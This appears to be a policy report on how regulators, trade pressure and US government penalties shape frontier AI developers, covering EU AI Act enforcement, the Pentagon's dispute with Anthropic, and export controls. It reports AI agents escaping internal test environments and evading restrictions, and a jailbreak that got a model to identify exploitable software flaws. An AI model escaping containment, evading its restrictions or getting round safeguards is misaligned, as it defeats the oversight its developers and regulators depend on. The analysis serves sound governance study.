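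There is no sign that investors objected when Anthropic's new policy dropped a safety promise. Twelve days before the policy took effect, Anthropic had raised money at a valuation of $380 billion, and by November its stock market value was more than three times as much. Its growing revenue explains most of that increase.

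## Do AI firms change course when regulators can close a market?

OpenAI and Anthropic lost few visible sales because of the accidents of 2026, but a regulator can take away every customer in a country at once. A firm that wants to stay in that market has to accept the regulator's terms. The effect on frontier AI development depends largely on whether the firm changes only what it sells in that country or also the model it trains for everyone.

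### The Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford uses the term "Brussels effect" for the European Union's power to set rules for firms worldwide without a treaty. A firm that wants European customers has to follow European rules in Europe, and it may follow them everywhere if separate versions would cost more. After the EU required a common charging port for phones, Apple moved the iPhone to USB-C worldwide in 2023. But when another EU law made Apple allow rival app stores in 2024, it did so only in the EU. Apple could limit the app stores to the EU because software can check where a user lives, but making iPhones with two kinds of port would have complicated manufacturing.

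Bradford lists five conditions for the effect. The market must be too large to give up, the regulator must be able to enforce its rules, and the rules must be stricter than those elsewhere. Firms must be unable to avoid the rules by moving, and making different versions of the product for different markets must be impractical or too expensive.

A hypothetical firm makes a profit of 100, of which 20 comes from Europe. A new European rule would cut its profit by 5 per cent wherever it complied. Complying everywhere would cost 5, while complying only in Europe would cost 1 plus the cost of making a separate version. The firm would therefore adopt the rule worldwide if a separate version cost more than 4. But if the rule required a training delay that cost 25, the firm would do better to leave Europe and lose 20. It may lose even less by selling Europeans an older model.

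Frontier models meet the last condition only in part. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) sets out two opposing views. The first is that European privacy law made firms rebuild their data systems, whereas AI rules mostly add paperwork, so a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give full risk documents only to Europeans. The second is that the safety measures in the EU's voluntary code of practice apply to the model itself, so adapting the model for each market would be expensive and firms that sign the code will follow it worldwide.

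The second view is more convincing for work a developer does once, such as testing a model's hacking skills or protecting the model from theft. The first view is more convincing for filters and refusals, because a firm can switch them on by country.

Neither view accounts for a firm that decides not to sell. The firm can withhold a model from Europe and continue training unchanged, or use the model only internally. Closing a market threatens sales, but the break-ins of 2026 happened during testing, before anyone had bought the models involved.

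### Italy's block on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was the first Western regulator to block a leading chatbot. On 31 March 2023 it announced that OpenAI had to stop processing Italians' data immediately. The Garante cited a recent bug that had shown some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. It also objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on personal data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI then blocked access to ChatGPT from Italy.

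In April the Garante set conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI had to explain how it used data, let people object to their data being used in training, offer ways to correct or erase false information, and introduce age checks. OpenAI met enough of them to restore service in Italy on 28 April. Some of the changes applied well beyond Italy. OpenAI offered the objection form across the EU, and that week it gave users everywhere a way to keep new conversations out of training.

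The risk that other regulators would follow Italy was probably a bigger reason for OpenAI's quick response than its Italian sales. European data regulators set up a joint ChatGPT task force two weeks after the block. Italian sales can hardly have been the main reason. When the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, the company said it would appeal and called the fine nearly 20 times its Italian revenue for the period, which puts that revenue at less than €1 million.

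By contrast, when the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, questioned the Chinese developer DeepSeek in January 2025, DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante ordered a block, but DeepSeek had few paying customers in Italy to lose, and anyone could still download its models.

### The blocks on Grok

Grok is the chatbot of SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Just before Christmas 2025, his social network X added a button for editing images with Grok, according to Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni*. Users began using it to undress people in photographs, including children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a figure from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, of at least 23,000 sexual images of children.

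Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026. Malaysia followed the next day and the Philippines within a week. All three wanted safeguards against sexualised images. On 14 January X said that Grok's account on the network would no longer edit photographs to show real people in revealing clothing, whoever the user was. It would also stop generating such images of real people in countries where they were illegal. The Philippines and Malaysia restored access later that month, and Indonesia did so conditionally on 1 February.

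The blocks probably contributed to these changes, but X was also under pressure from other authorities. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, had opened an investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general announced one on the day X changed its policy. X applied one of the limits only where the law required it, which is clearer evidence of regulation's effect. It also shows how easily a firm can vary an AI product by country.

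The safeguards did not fully work. Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images when users said the people shown had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*. By October Ofcom had disclosed further restrictions on Grok and was preparing to decide whether X had broken the law.

The European Commission opened its own investigation of X in January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and had not reached a decision by early December. Vergnolle asks what Europeans can expect in more contested cases if the Commission cannot enforce the law over images of child abuse. The same worry applies to frontier AI, where regulators and firms disagree about which risks are real and how to measure them.

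European legislators moved faster than the investigation. An EU ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of children, or of people without their consent, applies from 2 December 2026. The Commission also formally asked Google, Apple and Meta whether people could still find such apps through their services, according to Mejor Informado's *UE prohíbe deepfakes sexuales sin consentimiento y regula apps*.

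### Products withheld and data left out

Some firms have delayed releasing products in Europe. Google launched its Bard chatbot in about 180 countries in May 2023 but did not offer it in the EU until July, after discussions with the Irish data regulator. Apple announced its AI features for the iPhone in 2024 but held them back from European iPhones until April 2025, blaming EU competition rules.

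Meta is the clearest example of a firm that withheld models from a market but kept training them. In July 2024 it said it would not release its coming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because the rules there were unpredictable. Two months later it published the first of them under a licence that excluded people and companies based in the EU.

Regulators have changed training itself mainly through privacy law. Ireland's privacy regulator oversees Meta and X because both have their European headquarters there. In 2024 it persuaded them to keep Europeans' posts out of their training data. Meta later went ahead with training on the posts, after telling users how to object.

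| Case | What the regulator wanted | What the firm changed | Known effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Privacy rights and age checks | Notices, forms and settings | People could keep some data out |
| Meta in Ireland, 2024 | A delay in training on Europeans' posts | Held back its AI assistant until March 2025 | Went without those posts for about a year |
| X in Ireland, 2024 | An end to training Grok on certain European posts | Agreed to stop using them | Went without those posts |
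| DeepSeek in Italy, 2025 | Answers about its use of personal data | Nothing; it rejected European jurisdiction | None |
| Grok in Asia, 2026 | Safeguards against sexualised images | Limits on image editing, some only in certain countries | None |

These cases show that firms will change a product, and sometimes their data, to keep a market. But no regulator asked a firm to train a less capable model or to delay a training run until it had better safety measures, so the cases don't show whether a firm would give up a capability it thought it needed to compete.

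### What the European Commission can do

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or punish violations until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission's AI Office now supervises developers.

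The European Commission can request documents, get access to a model for testing, and order a firm to reduce a risk, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also restrict a model's access to the EU market. These powers apply wherever the developer is based, and the Commission can fine a firm just for refusing a request for information, The Next Web reports.

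The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a firm's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for firms with a turnover above €500 million, which include the leading American developers. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.24 billion. At that rate, its revenue for the full year would be about $44.3 billion, which would make the maximum fine about $1.3 billion.

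The maximum fine is roughly 11 days of Anthropic's sales, or a thousandth of its value on its first day of trading. If the fine were the only penalty, a firm that expected to lose more by delaying an important model would do better to pay it. Exclusion from the market is a much greater threat. If a fifth of Anthropic's revenue came from the EU, a year's exclusion would cost it almost $9 billion in sales, nearly seven times the maximum fine.

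The AI Office may have too few people to use these powers well. It employs about 125, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation for at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

### Enforcement after the 2026 break-ins

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for developers of the riskiest models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. About ten companies with the most advanced models had to answer questions on safety, and about 20 received questions on copyright and training data. The recipients included Chinese firms, and the Commission enclosed guidance on how outside experts should test models, according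 to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*.

OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily handed over documents about their break-ins. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office found these documents insufficient and sent formal requests. On 6 November the AI Office asked both firms how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe.

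| Date in 2026 | Step by the Commission | Response or result |
|---|---|---|
| 24 August | First formal requests to developers | Firms replied |
| By mid-October | Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about security, outside testing and monitoring | Both replied |
| 6 November | Further questions to both about the incidents | Replies reportedly arrived on 24 November |
| Early December | Plans for formal proceedings, possibly delayed until January | No announced proceedings, finding or fine |

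The last row is based on unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Officially, the Commission said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

Even when firms have a legal duty to report incidents, a regulator that relies on their reports cannot punish incidents the firms have failed to notice. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported incidents, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)).

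The Commission may also lack authority over the break-ins. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. Many lawyers therefore think the Act does not cover models that escaped during internal tests.

A Commission official told Euronews that the rules apply if a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market. This broad reading could lead to the first legal disputes between the Commission and the firms, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Bloomberg's sources say the Commission could also treat the escapes as a failure to assess risk during internal research. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* notes that developers of the riskiest models must assess and reduce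 risks from development as well as from use.

The dispute affects what the law can deter. On the official's reading, a developer has a reason to contain its tests, because it could be fined if an escape reaches Europe. But the rules would not penalize it for training a dangerous model that stays inside the company.

European enforcement does not appear to have caused the pauses of 2026. OpenAI announced its August pause before the AI Office sent its first requests, and Anthropic disclosed its break-ins three days before the Commission gained its powers. Either firm may have acted partly because it expected questions from European regulators. OpenAI's second pause, in September, came after the first requests, but the company attributed it to an agent that had evaded its restrictions. Neither firm has publicly linked a change in training to the Commission's demands.

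### American pressure on regulators

Countries that regulate American technology companies also risk US trade restrictions. In February 2025 President Trump ordered his officials to consider tariffs against countries whose taxes, fines or rules burdened these companies. In August he threatened to impose extra tariffs on countries with such rules and to limit exports of American technology and chips to them. The export limits would use the chip supply to protect American AI firms from regulation, whereas others have proposed using it to make AI firms more careful.

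The United States has repeated these threats when the EU enforced its laws. After the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025 for abusing its position in online advertising, Trump threatened a trade investigation. The Commission fined X €120 million that December for breaches unrelated to Grok. Within weeks, the United States barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed Europe's platform law, from entering the country. It also named European companies it might penalise in return, including Mistral, France's leading AI developer.

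The trade at stake is far larger than any fine for an AI developer. The EU exported about €530 billion of goods to the United States in 2024. A tariff increase of one percentage point would add more than €5 billion a year to the cost of those goods, about four times the maximum fine calculated for Anthropic. American importers would pay part of that, but European exporters would still lose sales. An EU official admitted to AFP that the bloc might hesitate to use its full powers against American firms because Europe depends on American technology.

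The EU has softened some of its rules since the pressure began. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would drop a planned AI liability law that would have made it easier for victims to win compensation. In November it proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. Five days later Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, told the EU to relax its digital rules if it wanted lower tariffs on steel and aluminium. The final amendments postponed most of the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027. The rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products will apply from August 2028 instead of August 2027, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

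American pressure may have contributed, but European companies had also asked for a delay, and the technical standards that firms needed were late. The postponement did not directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, as Lawfare explains, and those powers took effect on schedule. The same amendments introduced the ban on sexualised images. If Washington wanted to protect American frontier developers, the postponement did little to help them.

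The EU has also kept enforcing its laws despite the threats. It fined X a little over three months after Trump's warning about tariffs and chips, and in July 2026 it accepted the company's plan to correct the violations (Le Courrier du Vietnam's *L’UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l’amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026)). The pressure may have had more effect on timing and on which cases the Commission pursues. Those effects are harder to see, just as states that never started a nuclear programme for fear of sanctions are hard to count.

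Virkkunen wants Europe to build its own frontier models so that it depends less on American and Chinese ones. This would make the EU harder to threaten but would also give European governments an AI industry to protect. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), a think-tank report with support from Amazon and Microsoft, recommends working with middle powers on common rules instead.

Shared rules could also spread the burden of American retaliation across several governments, but few outside the EU have binding ones. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer and found that only 22 per cent of the relevant provisions were in binding law. Of the twenty, only the EU legally requires developers to have their models evaluated. The United States can therefore concentrate its retaliation on the EU, and a developer that gave up the European market could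 sell the same model in the other nineteen without being required to have it evaluated.

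## What did the American measures against Anthropic in 2026 show?

The American government has more power over the leading AI developers than any foreign regulator does. It can stop buying from them, tell its contractors to drop them and restrict what they export. In 2026 it did all three to Anthropic. In February and March the Pentagon moved to cut the company off because Anthropic would not lift two limits on military use of its models. In June the Commerce Department barred foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models because officials thought the models' safeguards were too weak.

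### The Pentagon's ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use let the military use Claude for offensive hacking and analysing foreign intelligence, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which sets out the undisputed facts. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible.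 He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war (the administration's new title for the defence secretary), gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. He was therefore threatening to treat the same company either as a danger to national security or as essential. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

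President Trump announced the penalty on social media the next day, more than an hour before the deadline. He ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The law firm Willkie (2026) noted that neither man cited any legal authority.

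The formal designation that followed was narrower. Amodei (2026) told customers that it covered only their use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. The designation rested on two procurement laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" who may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a covered product |
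| Court | Federal district court in northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | Struck down on 27 August 2026 | Upheld by two votes to one on 25 September 2026 |
| Was it retaliation for Anthropic's public statements? | Yes | No, it resulted from a contract dispute |

### Why the courts disagreed

Judge Rita Lin, who decided the California case, found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. The government's only justification was a four-page memorandum in which Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Two days after the memorandum's date, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a contract. Michael also warned in the memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but the company gave evidence,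 which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access or change a model once the Pentagon has it.

The appeals court relied on a broader law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude simply by training it to refuse certain tasks, whatever its reasons. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions. It saw no retaliation, because the Pentagon had kept working with Anthropic through years of the company's public statements about AI safety. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covered subversive or deceptive manipulation and that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor whose lawful restrictions it disliked.

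Independent lawyers have also warned that the ruling is broad. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* points out that the court's reasoning could apply to any software company that can update its product remotely or cut off a customer for not paying.

The Pentagon's supporters say that the military cannot rely on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. Thayer (2026) makes this case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. The concern is serious, because a commander needs to know before an operation whether a model will refuse a task. It is a reason to choose another supplier, which Judge Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do, but it does not justify making a defence contractor stop using Claude for unrelated work.

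On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the case was still open that month. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in Pentagon work, but the ruling does not cover the rest of the government.

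### The price of refusing

The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 0.2 per cent of Anthropic's revenue at its 2026 rate. The measures posed a much larger threat to its other business. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted the company, worried about the measures, and one partner switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told Judge Lin that the full measures could cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

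CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports that the company later claimed to have lost billions in business. The figures are Anthropic's own, and large losses helped its case in court. Judge Lin had blocked the broadest measures on 26 March, after only a month. The appeals court was sceptical of the claimed damage to Anthropic's reputation because the company's reported valuation had risen since the ban, from $380 billion in February to more than $900 billion.

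The penalty did not make Anthropic give way. In its statement of 27 February, the company said that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position. Giving way might not have protected it anyway. Judge Lin read one of the government's court filings as conceding that accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have been enough, because officials would still have feared that Anthropic might secretly alter the model. Anthropic could not have known this in February, when Hegseth's ultimatum implied that agreement would end the matter. A firm that receives a similar demand now has less reason to expect that agreeing would settle it.

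### The order on Fable and Mythos

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 was on general sale, and Mythos 5 was the same model without its hacking safeguards, available only to vetted organisations. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the department's letter gave no details of the security concern behind the order. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

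*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes this as the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to chips. The exact legal basis is less certain. A lawyer at Baker McKenzie had not seen the order but expected it to rest partly on the general export regulations, which can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Digital Applied (2026) described the order as an "is informed" letter, which the Bureau of Industry and Security uses to tell a particular company that it needs a licence. That account comes from a vendor's blog post, but it fits the licence requirement that Woodward and Rogoyski describe.

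The order followed a report that researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets round a model's safeguards. Their method led Fable 5 to identify software weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. Bracy, in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, cites a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the finding to the government.

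Officials thought the finding proved there was a security risk. One told Politico that officials had used export controls only after "begging them for hours to work with us". Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said that less capable models could do similar things. It argued that holding every developer to this standard would essentially halt new releases across the industry. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the order. They wrote that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but not uniquely so, and that the order had taken the best tools away from defenders.

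Outsiders could not easily judge how dangerous the jailbreak was. A Baker McKenzie lawyer thought it probably affected only a limited set of safeguards. A small weakness may matter more in a very capable model than in an ordinary one, so officials had some reason to worry. But they had not told developers in advance which weaknesses would lead to a ban. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* notes that a recent executive order had explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing, and that critics saw the action against Anthropic as de facto licensing.

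Officials seem to have been worried about powerful models in general when they issued the order, whatever they thought of Anthropic. They also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, although OpenAI had agreed to supply the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting. That request is evidence against a political motive, which is easy to suspect because the order came while Anthropic was suing the administration.

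### The terms of return

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced that access would resume the next day, nearly three weeks after the shutdown. By then Anthropic had added safeguards against the Amazon researchers' method and had committed to work with the government on standards for security assessments. Fable 5 also became less useful for some customers, because certain routine coding and debugging tasks would now go to an older model, Opus 4.8 (RANE, 2026).

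Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. His wording suggests that, at least in this case, a developer needed permission under what had been a voluntary system.

The suspension had little visible effect on Anthropic's value. Its shares were not yet listed, but a contract that tracked their price fell by only about 3.7 per cent, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic ban forces investor rethink of political risk*. The lost sales may also have been modest. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* reports that the models were expensive to run and that Anthropic had planned to include them in paid subscriptions for only two weeks before charging extra. The larger risk was that customers would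 stop trusting American models to remain available.

### Foreign buyers

Foreign customers lost the models without warning and, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, had no contractual remedy. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said it was never a good idea to have only one option. France's prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, said the order showed that France needed "strategic autonomy" in AI. Earlier that month, the European Union had proposed measures to reduce its dependence on foreign technology, so the order strengthened an existing policy.

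Chinese developers used the order to promote their own models. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised it as a model that anyone could download and run without fear of losing access. Its shares rose by 33 per cent the following Monday. Graylin and Rosenwasser call the release "the market's reply" and also mention new models from Brazil and Japan. The order helped Z.ai market GLM-5.2 but cannot have caused the company to build it, because training a frontier model takes much longer than a day.

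A shift to such models could make AI use less safe. The British and American test of Kimi K3 in July found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. Foreign customers who leave American developers also reduce the revenue that Washington can threaten, but they have few equivalent suppliers. Leicht told Axios that Chinese models would be an attractive back-up for some uses, although no country was close enough to the United States in data centres or chip production to make the administration reconsider.

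### What each penalty rewarded

The Pentagon's action rewarded suppliers that left decisions about military use to the government. Hegseth had told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised its concerns. According to Armstrong's *The US just blacklisted an AI company. Is yours next?*, SpaceXAI, then called xAI, accepted all lawful uses of Grok without adding restrictions of its own. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, claimed that his company's agreement referred to existing law to preserve the limits Anthropic had wanted. Armstrong could not tell whether the agreement differed in substance or only in presentation, so the government rewarded either weaker limits or just more acceptable wording.

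The June order was much closer to a penalty that could restrain risky development, because it responded to a possible danger and ended once Anthropic had repaired a safeguard and given officials a say over release. But it restricted only who could use two finished models, so Anthropic could still train a more powerful one.

A similar order against a model still in development would hurt a laboratory more. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that up to 70 per cent of the technical staff at leading laboratories were born abroad. Some of them will be American citizens, but a ban on foreign nationals could still take many engineers off the work.

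Within four months, the American government punished Anthropic first for having too many limits and then for having too few. The two decisions are consistent if officials want the American military to have full access to dangerous capabilities and foreigners to have none. A firm that depends on the government has a reason to serve those aims, but it can do so without building less powerful systems. Economic exposure gives officials influence over a developer, and whether AI development becomes safer depends on how they use that influence.

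Under the appeals court's ruling, a restriction that a developer trains into its model can count as a supply-chain risk. A safety measure that helps a firm keep its export permission could therefore get it excluded from military contracts.

### What the firms did afterwards

The two penalties had different effects on later behaviour, and the clearest changes followed the June order.

| Possible change | What happened | Evidence that a penalty caused it |
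|---|---|---|
| Dropping limits on military use | Anthropic kept both of its limits | None, since Anthropic resisted |
| Stronger safeguards | Anthropic changed Fable 5 before its return | Strong |
| Seeking approval first | Anthropic committed to shared standards for assessments | Fairly strong, though it already favoured government testing |
| Limiting or delaying releases | Officials asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6; OpenAI later slowed Astra and shelved GPT-6.1 | Fairly strong for GPT-5.6; weak for the later steps, which followed accidents |
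| Disclosing less | Both firms disclosed break-ins by their models in July | None visible |

Anthropic had worked with officials before the June order. It briefed several agencies on an earlier Mythos model before letting outsiders use it in April. Days before the order, Amodei published an essay supporting compulsory testing and government power to block unsafe releases. The order therefore cannot explain his view, although it may have made the company more willing to accept the government's judgment about a particular model.

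The GPT-5.6 case may be better evidence of deterrence. OpenAI received the request just after a rival had to switch off its two newest models for every customer, so it had good reason to think that refusing would be expensive. It may also have agreed with officials about the danger. Neither firm stopped releasing powerful models for long, since both released new ones in September.

### Whether firms will be less candid about risk

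A developer may give fewer warnings about its technology if it expects the government to use them against it. In a brief to Judge Lin, 38 employees of major AI companies argued that the measures against Anthropic threatened to "chill" debate among the people who best understand the technology. She agreed that such measures would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and the government did not dispute this. But she was judging the measures' likely effect, and did not have to find that any company had withheld a safety warning.

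There is better evidence that a firm's statements can be used against it. The appeals court's majority relied on Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude. Anthropic had reported that an earlier version of Mythos found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. Woodward and Rogoyski say this kind of capability reportedly prompted the June order. In November a think tank aligned with Trump cited the company's statements about the dangers of frontier AI when it urged the appeals court not to reopen the case, according to *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026).

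Suppose a firm discovers a jailbreak in its own model and would lose 10 if the model were banned. If it reports the jailbreak, it estimates a 50 per cent chance of a ban, so its expected loss is 5. If it stays silent, it estimates a 20 per cent chance that somebody else will report the jailbreak, in which case it would lose 15 from the ban and the damage to its reputation. Its expected loss from staying silent is therefore only 3, so it does better not to report. If the government banned only a fifth of the models whose developers reported a weakness, the expected loss from reporting would fall to 2, and reporting would be the better choice.

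So far the leading developers have continued to disclose serious problems. Anthropic revealed its models' break-ins a month after the government lifted the June order, and its stock-market filing warned of catastrophic risks. These disclosures are imperfect evidence of candour, because OpenAI made its disclosure only after Hugging Face had announced the breach, and a company selling shares has to list its risks. If firms became less candid, they would probably first withhold information they now publish voluntarily, such as detailed results of hacking tests, and outsiders may not notice what is missing.

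Outside testing makes it riskier for a developer to hide a weakness, since Amazon's researchers could report the jailbreak whether or not Anthropic disclosed it. But a developer that fears such reports can give outsiders less access to its models. The government could encourage developers both to disclose weaknesses and to allow outside testing by promising them a set period to repair a reported weakness before it considers a ban.

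## Does political culture explain who holds back?

Anthropic kept its two limits on military use despite the Pentagon's threats. Its leaders' beliefs explain that choice better than its financial interests do. The same may be true of other developers, and of governments with strong views about risk, technology and national greatness.

In the strongest version of this explanation, no ordinary penalty changes the decision. A threat of sanctions works on people who weigh losses against gains, but nobody can estimate either with any confidence for a first atomic bomb or a superintelligence, so leaders rely on their convictions instead. The model by Roussel and colleagues, for example, requires a figure for how bad it would be to lose control of an AI system, and no experiment can supply one.

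A milder version of the claim is that culture changes how much leaders value the gains and losses. The hypothetical country with a $2 trillion economy gave up a programme worth $100 billion because it expected sanctions to cost it $150 billion. A leader who valued the prestige of being first at another $60 billion would go ahead, since the programme would then be worth $160 billion. A leader who found the technology repugnant might refuse it even without the threat of sanctions.

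The relevant beliefs may belong to a leader, to the public or to the institutions that judge new technology. If they belong to the leader, policy should change when the leader does. If they belong to the public, they should restrain even a leader who disagrees with them. If they belong to institutions, the country should treat several technologies similarly, whoever is in office.

### Fear, pride and the bomb

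Forecasters in the 1960s expected 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the end of the 1970s, but there are still only nine. In *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006), Jacques Hymans concludes that most leaders never wanted the bomb. He attributes the difference between them and the few who did to each leader's "national identity conception", a sense of what the nation naturally stands for and how high it ranks among others.

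In the chapter *Leaders' national identity conceptions and nuclear choices*, Hymans sorts leaders into four types based on two distinctions and predicts what each type will want. The first is whether a leader sees a rival as an enemy with opposed values ("oppositional") or as a competitor within a larger community ("sportsmanlike"). The second is whether the leader sees their own nation as the rival's equal ("nationalist") or as naturally weaker ("subaltern").

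| Type of leader | Feeling towards the rival | Build a bomb? | Develop nuclear technology independently? | Seek a superpower's nuclear protection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oppositional nationalist | Fear and pride | Likely | Likely | Ambiguous to likely |
| Oppositional subaltern | Fear | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely |
| Sportsmanlike nationalist | Pride | Unlikely | Likely | Unlikely |
| Sportsmanlike subaltern | Neither | Unlikely | Unlikely | Ambiguous to unlikely |

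Fear makes leaders exaggerate a threat, think about it more crudely and want to act quickly. Pride makes them overrate their nation's abilities, discount the chance of accidents and prefer to act alone. A leader who feels only fear looks for a protector, and one who feels only pride sees no enemy that would justify a nuclear bomb. A leader who feels both is likely to decide in haste, wants the bomb partly to express what the nation is, and would give little thought to lost trade.

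Hymans sets some conditions. The country needs a little nuclear experience and intense dealings with the rival, and the leader needs a fair degree of control over the government.

*Isotopes and Identity* (Hymans, 2000) uses Australia as one of its main cases. It describes Robert Menzies, prime minister from 1949 to 1966, as fearing Asian communism and thinking Australia helpless without its "great and powerful friends". In 1950 Menzies agreed to let Britain test nuclear weapons on Australian soil, as a way of tying Britain to Australia's defence. He did not consult his cabinet or ask for anything in return, even the data needed to assess the effects on people. His cabinet rejected a proposal for tactical nuclear weapons in 1959. Menzies was still seeking British protection in 1961, when he asked Britain to recognise an obligation to provide a nuclear capability if Australia ever needed one.

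John Gorton feared the same enemy but had more faith in Australia. As a senator in 1957, he warned against relying solely on a deterrent held by Britain or the United States. As prime minister from 1968 to 1971, he backed a reactor at Jervis Bay that could have made plutonium for weapons, and he did not ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The reactor project lapsed after he lost office. Gough Whitlam's Labor government, which did not share the fear of Asian communism, ratified the treaty in 1973.

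The American sanctions laws did not yet exist, so they cannot explain Australia's change of course. But there are other possible explanations besides Hymans's. Gorton's successor, William McMahon, shelved the reactor largely because of its cost, and by the time Whitlam took office, President Nixon had visited Beijing and China looked less threatening.

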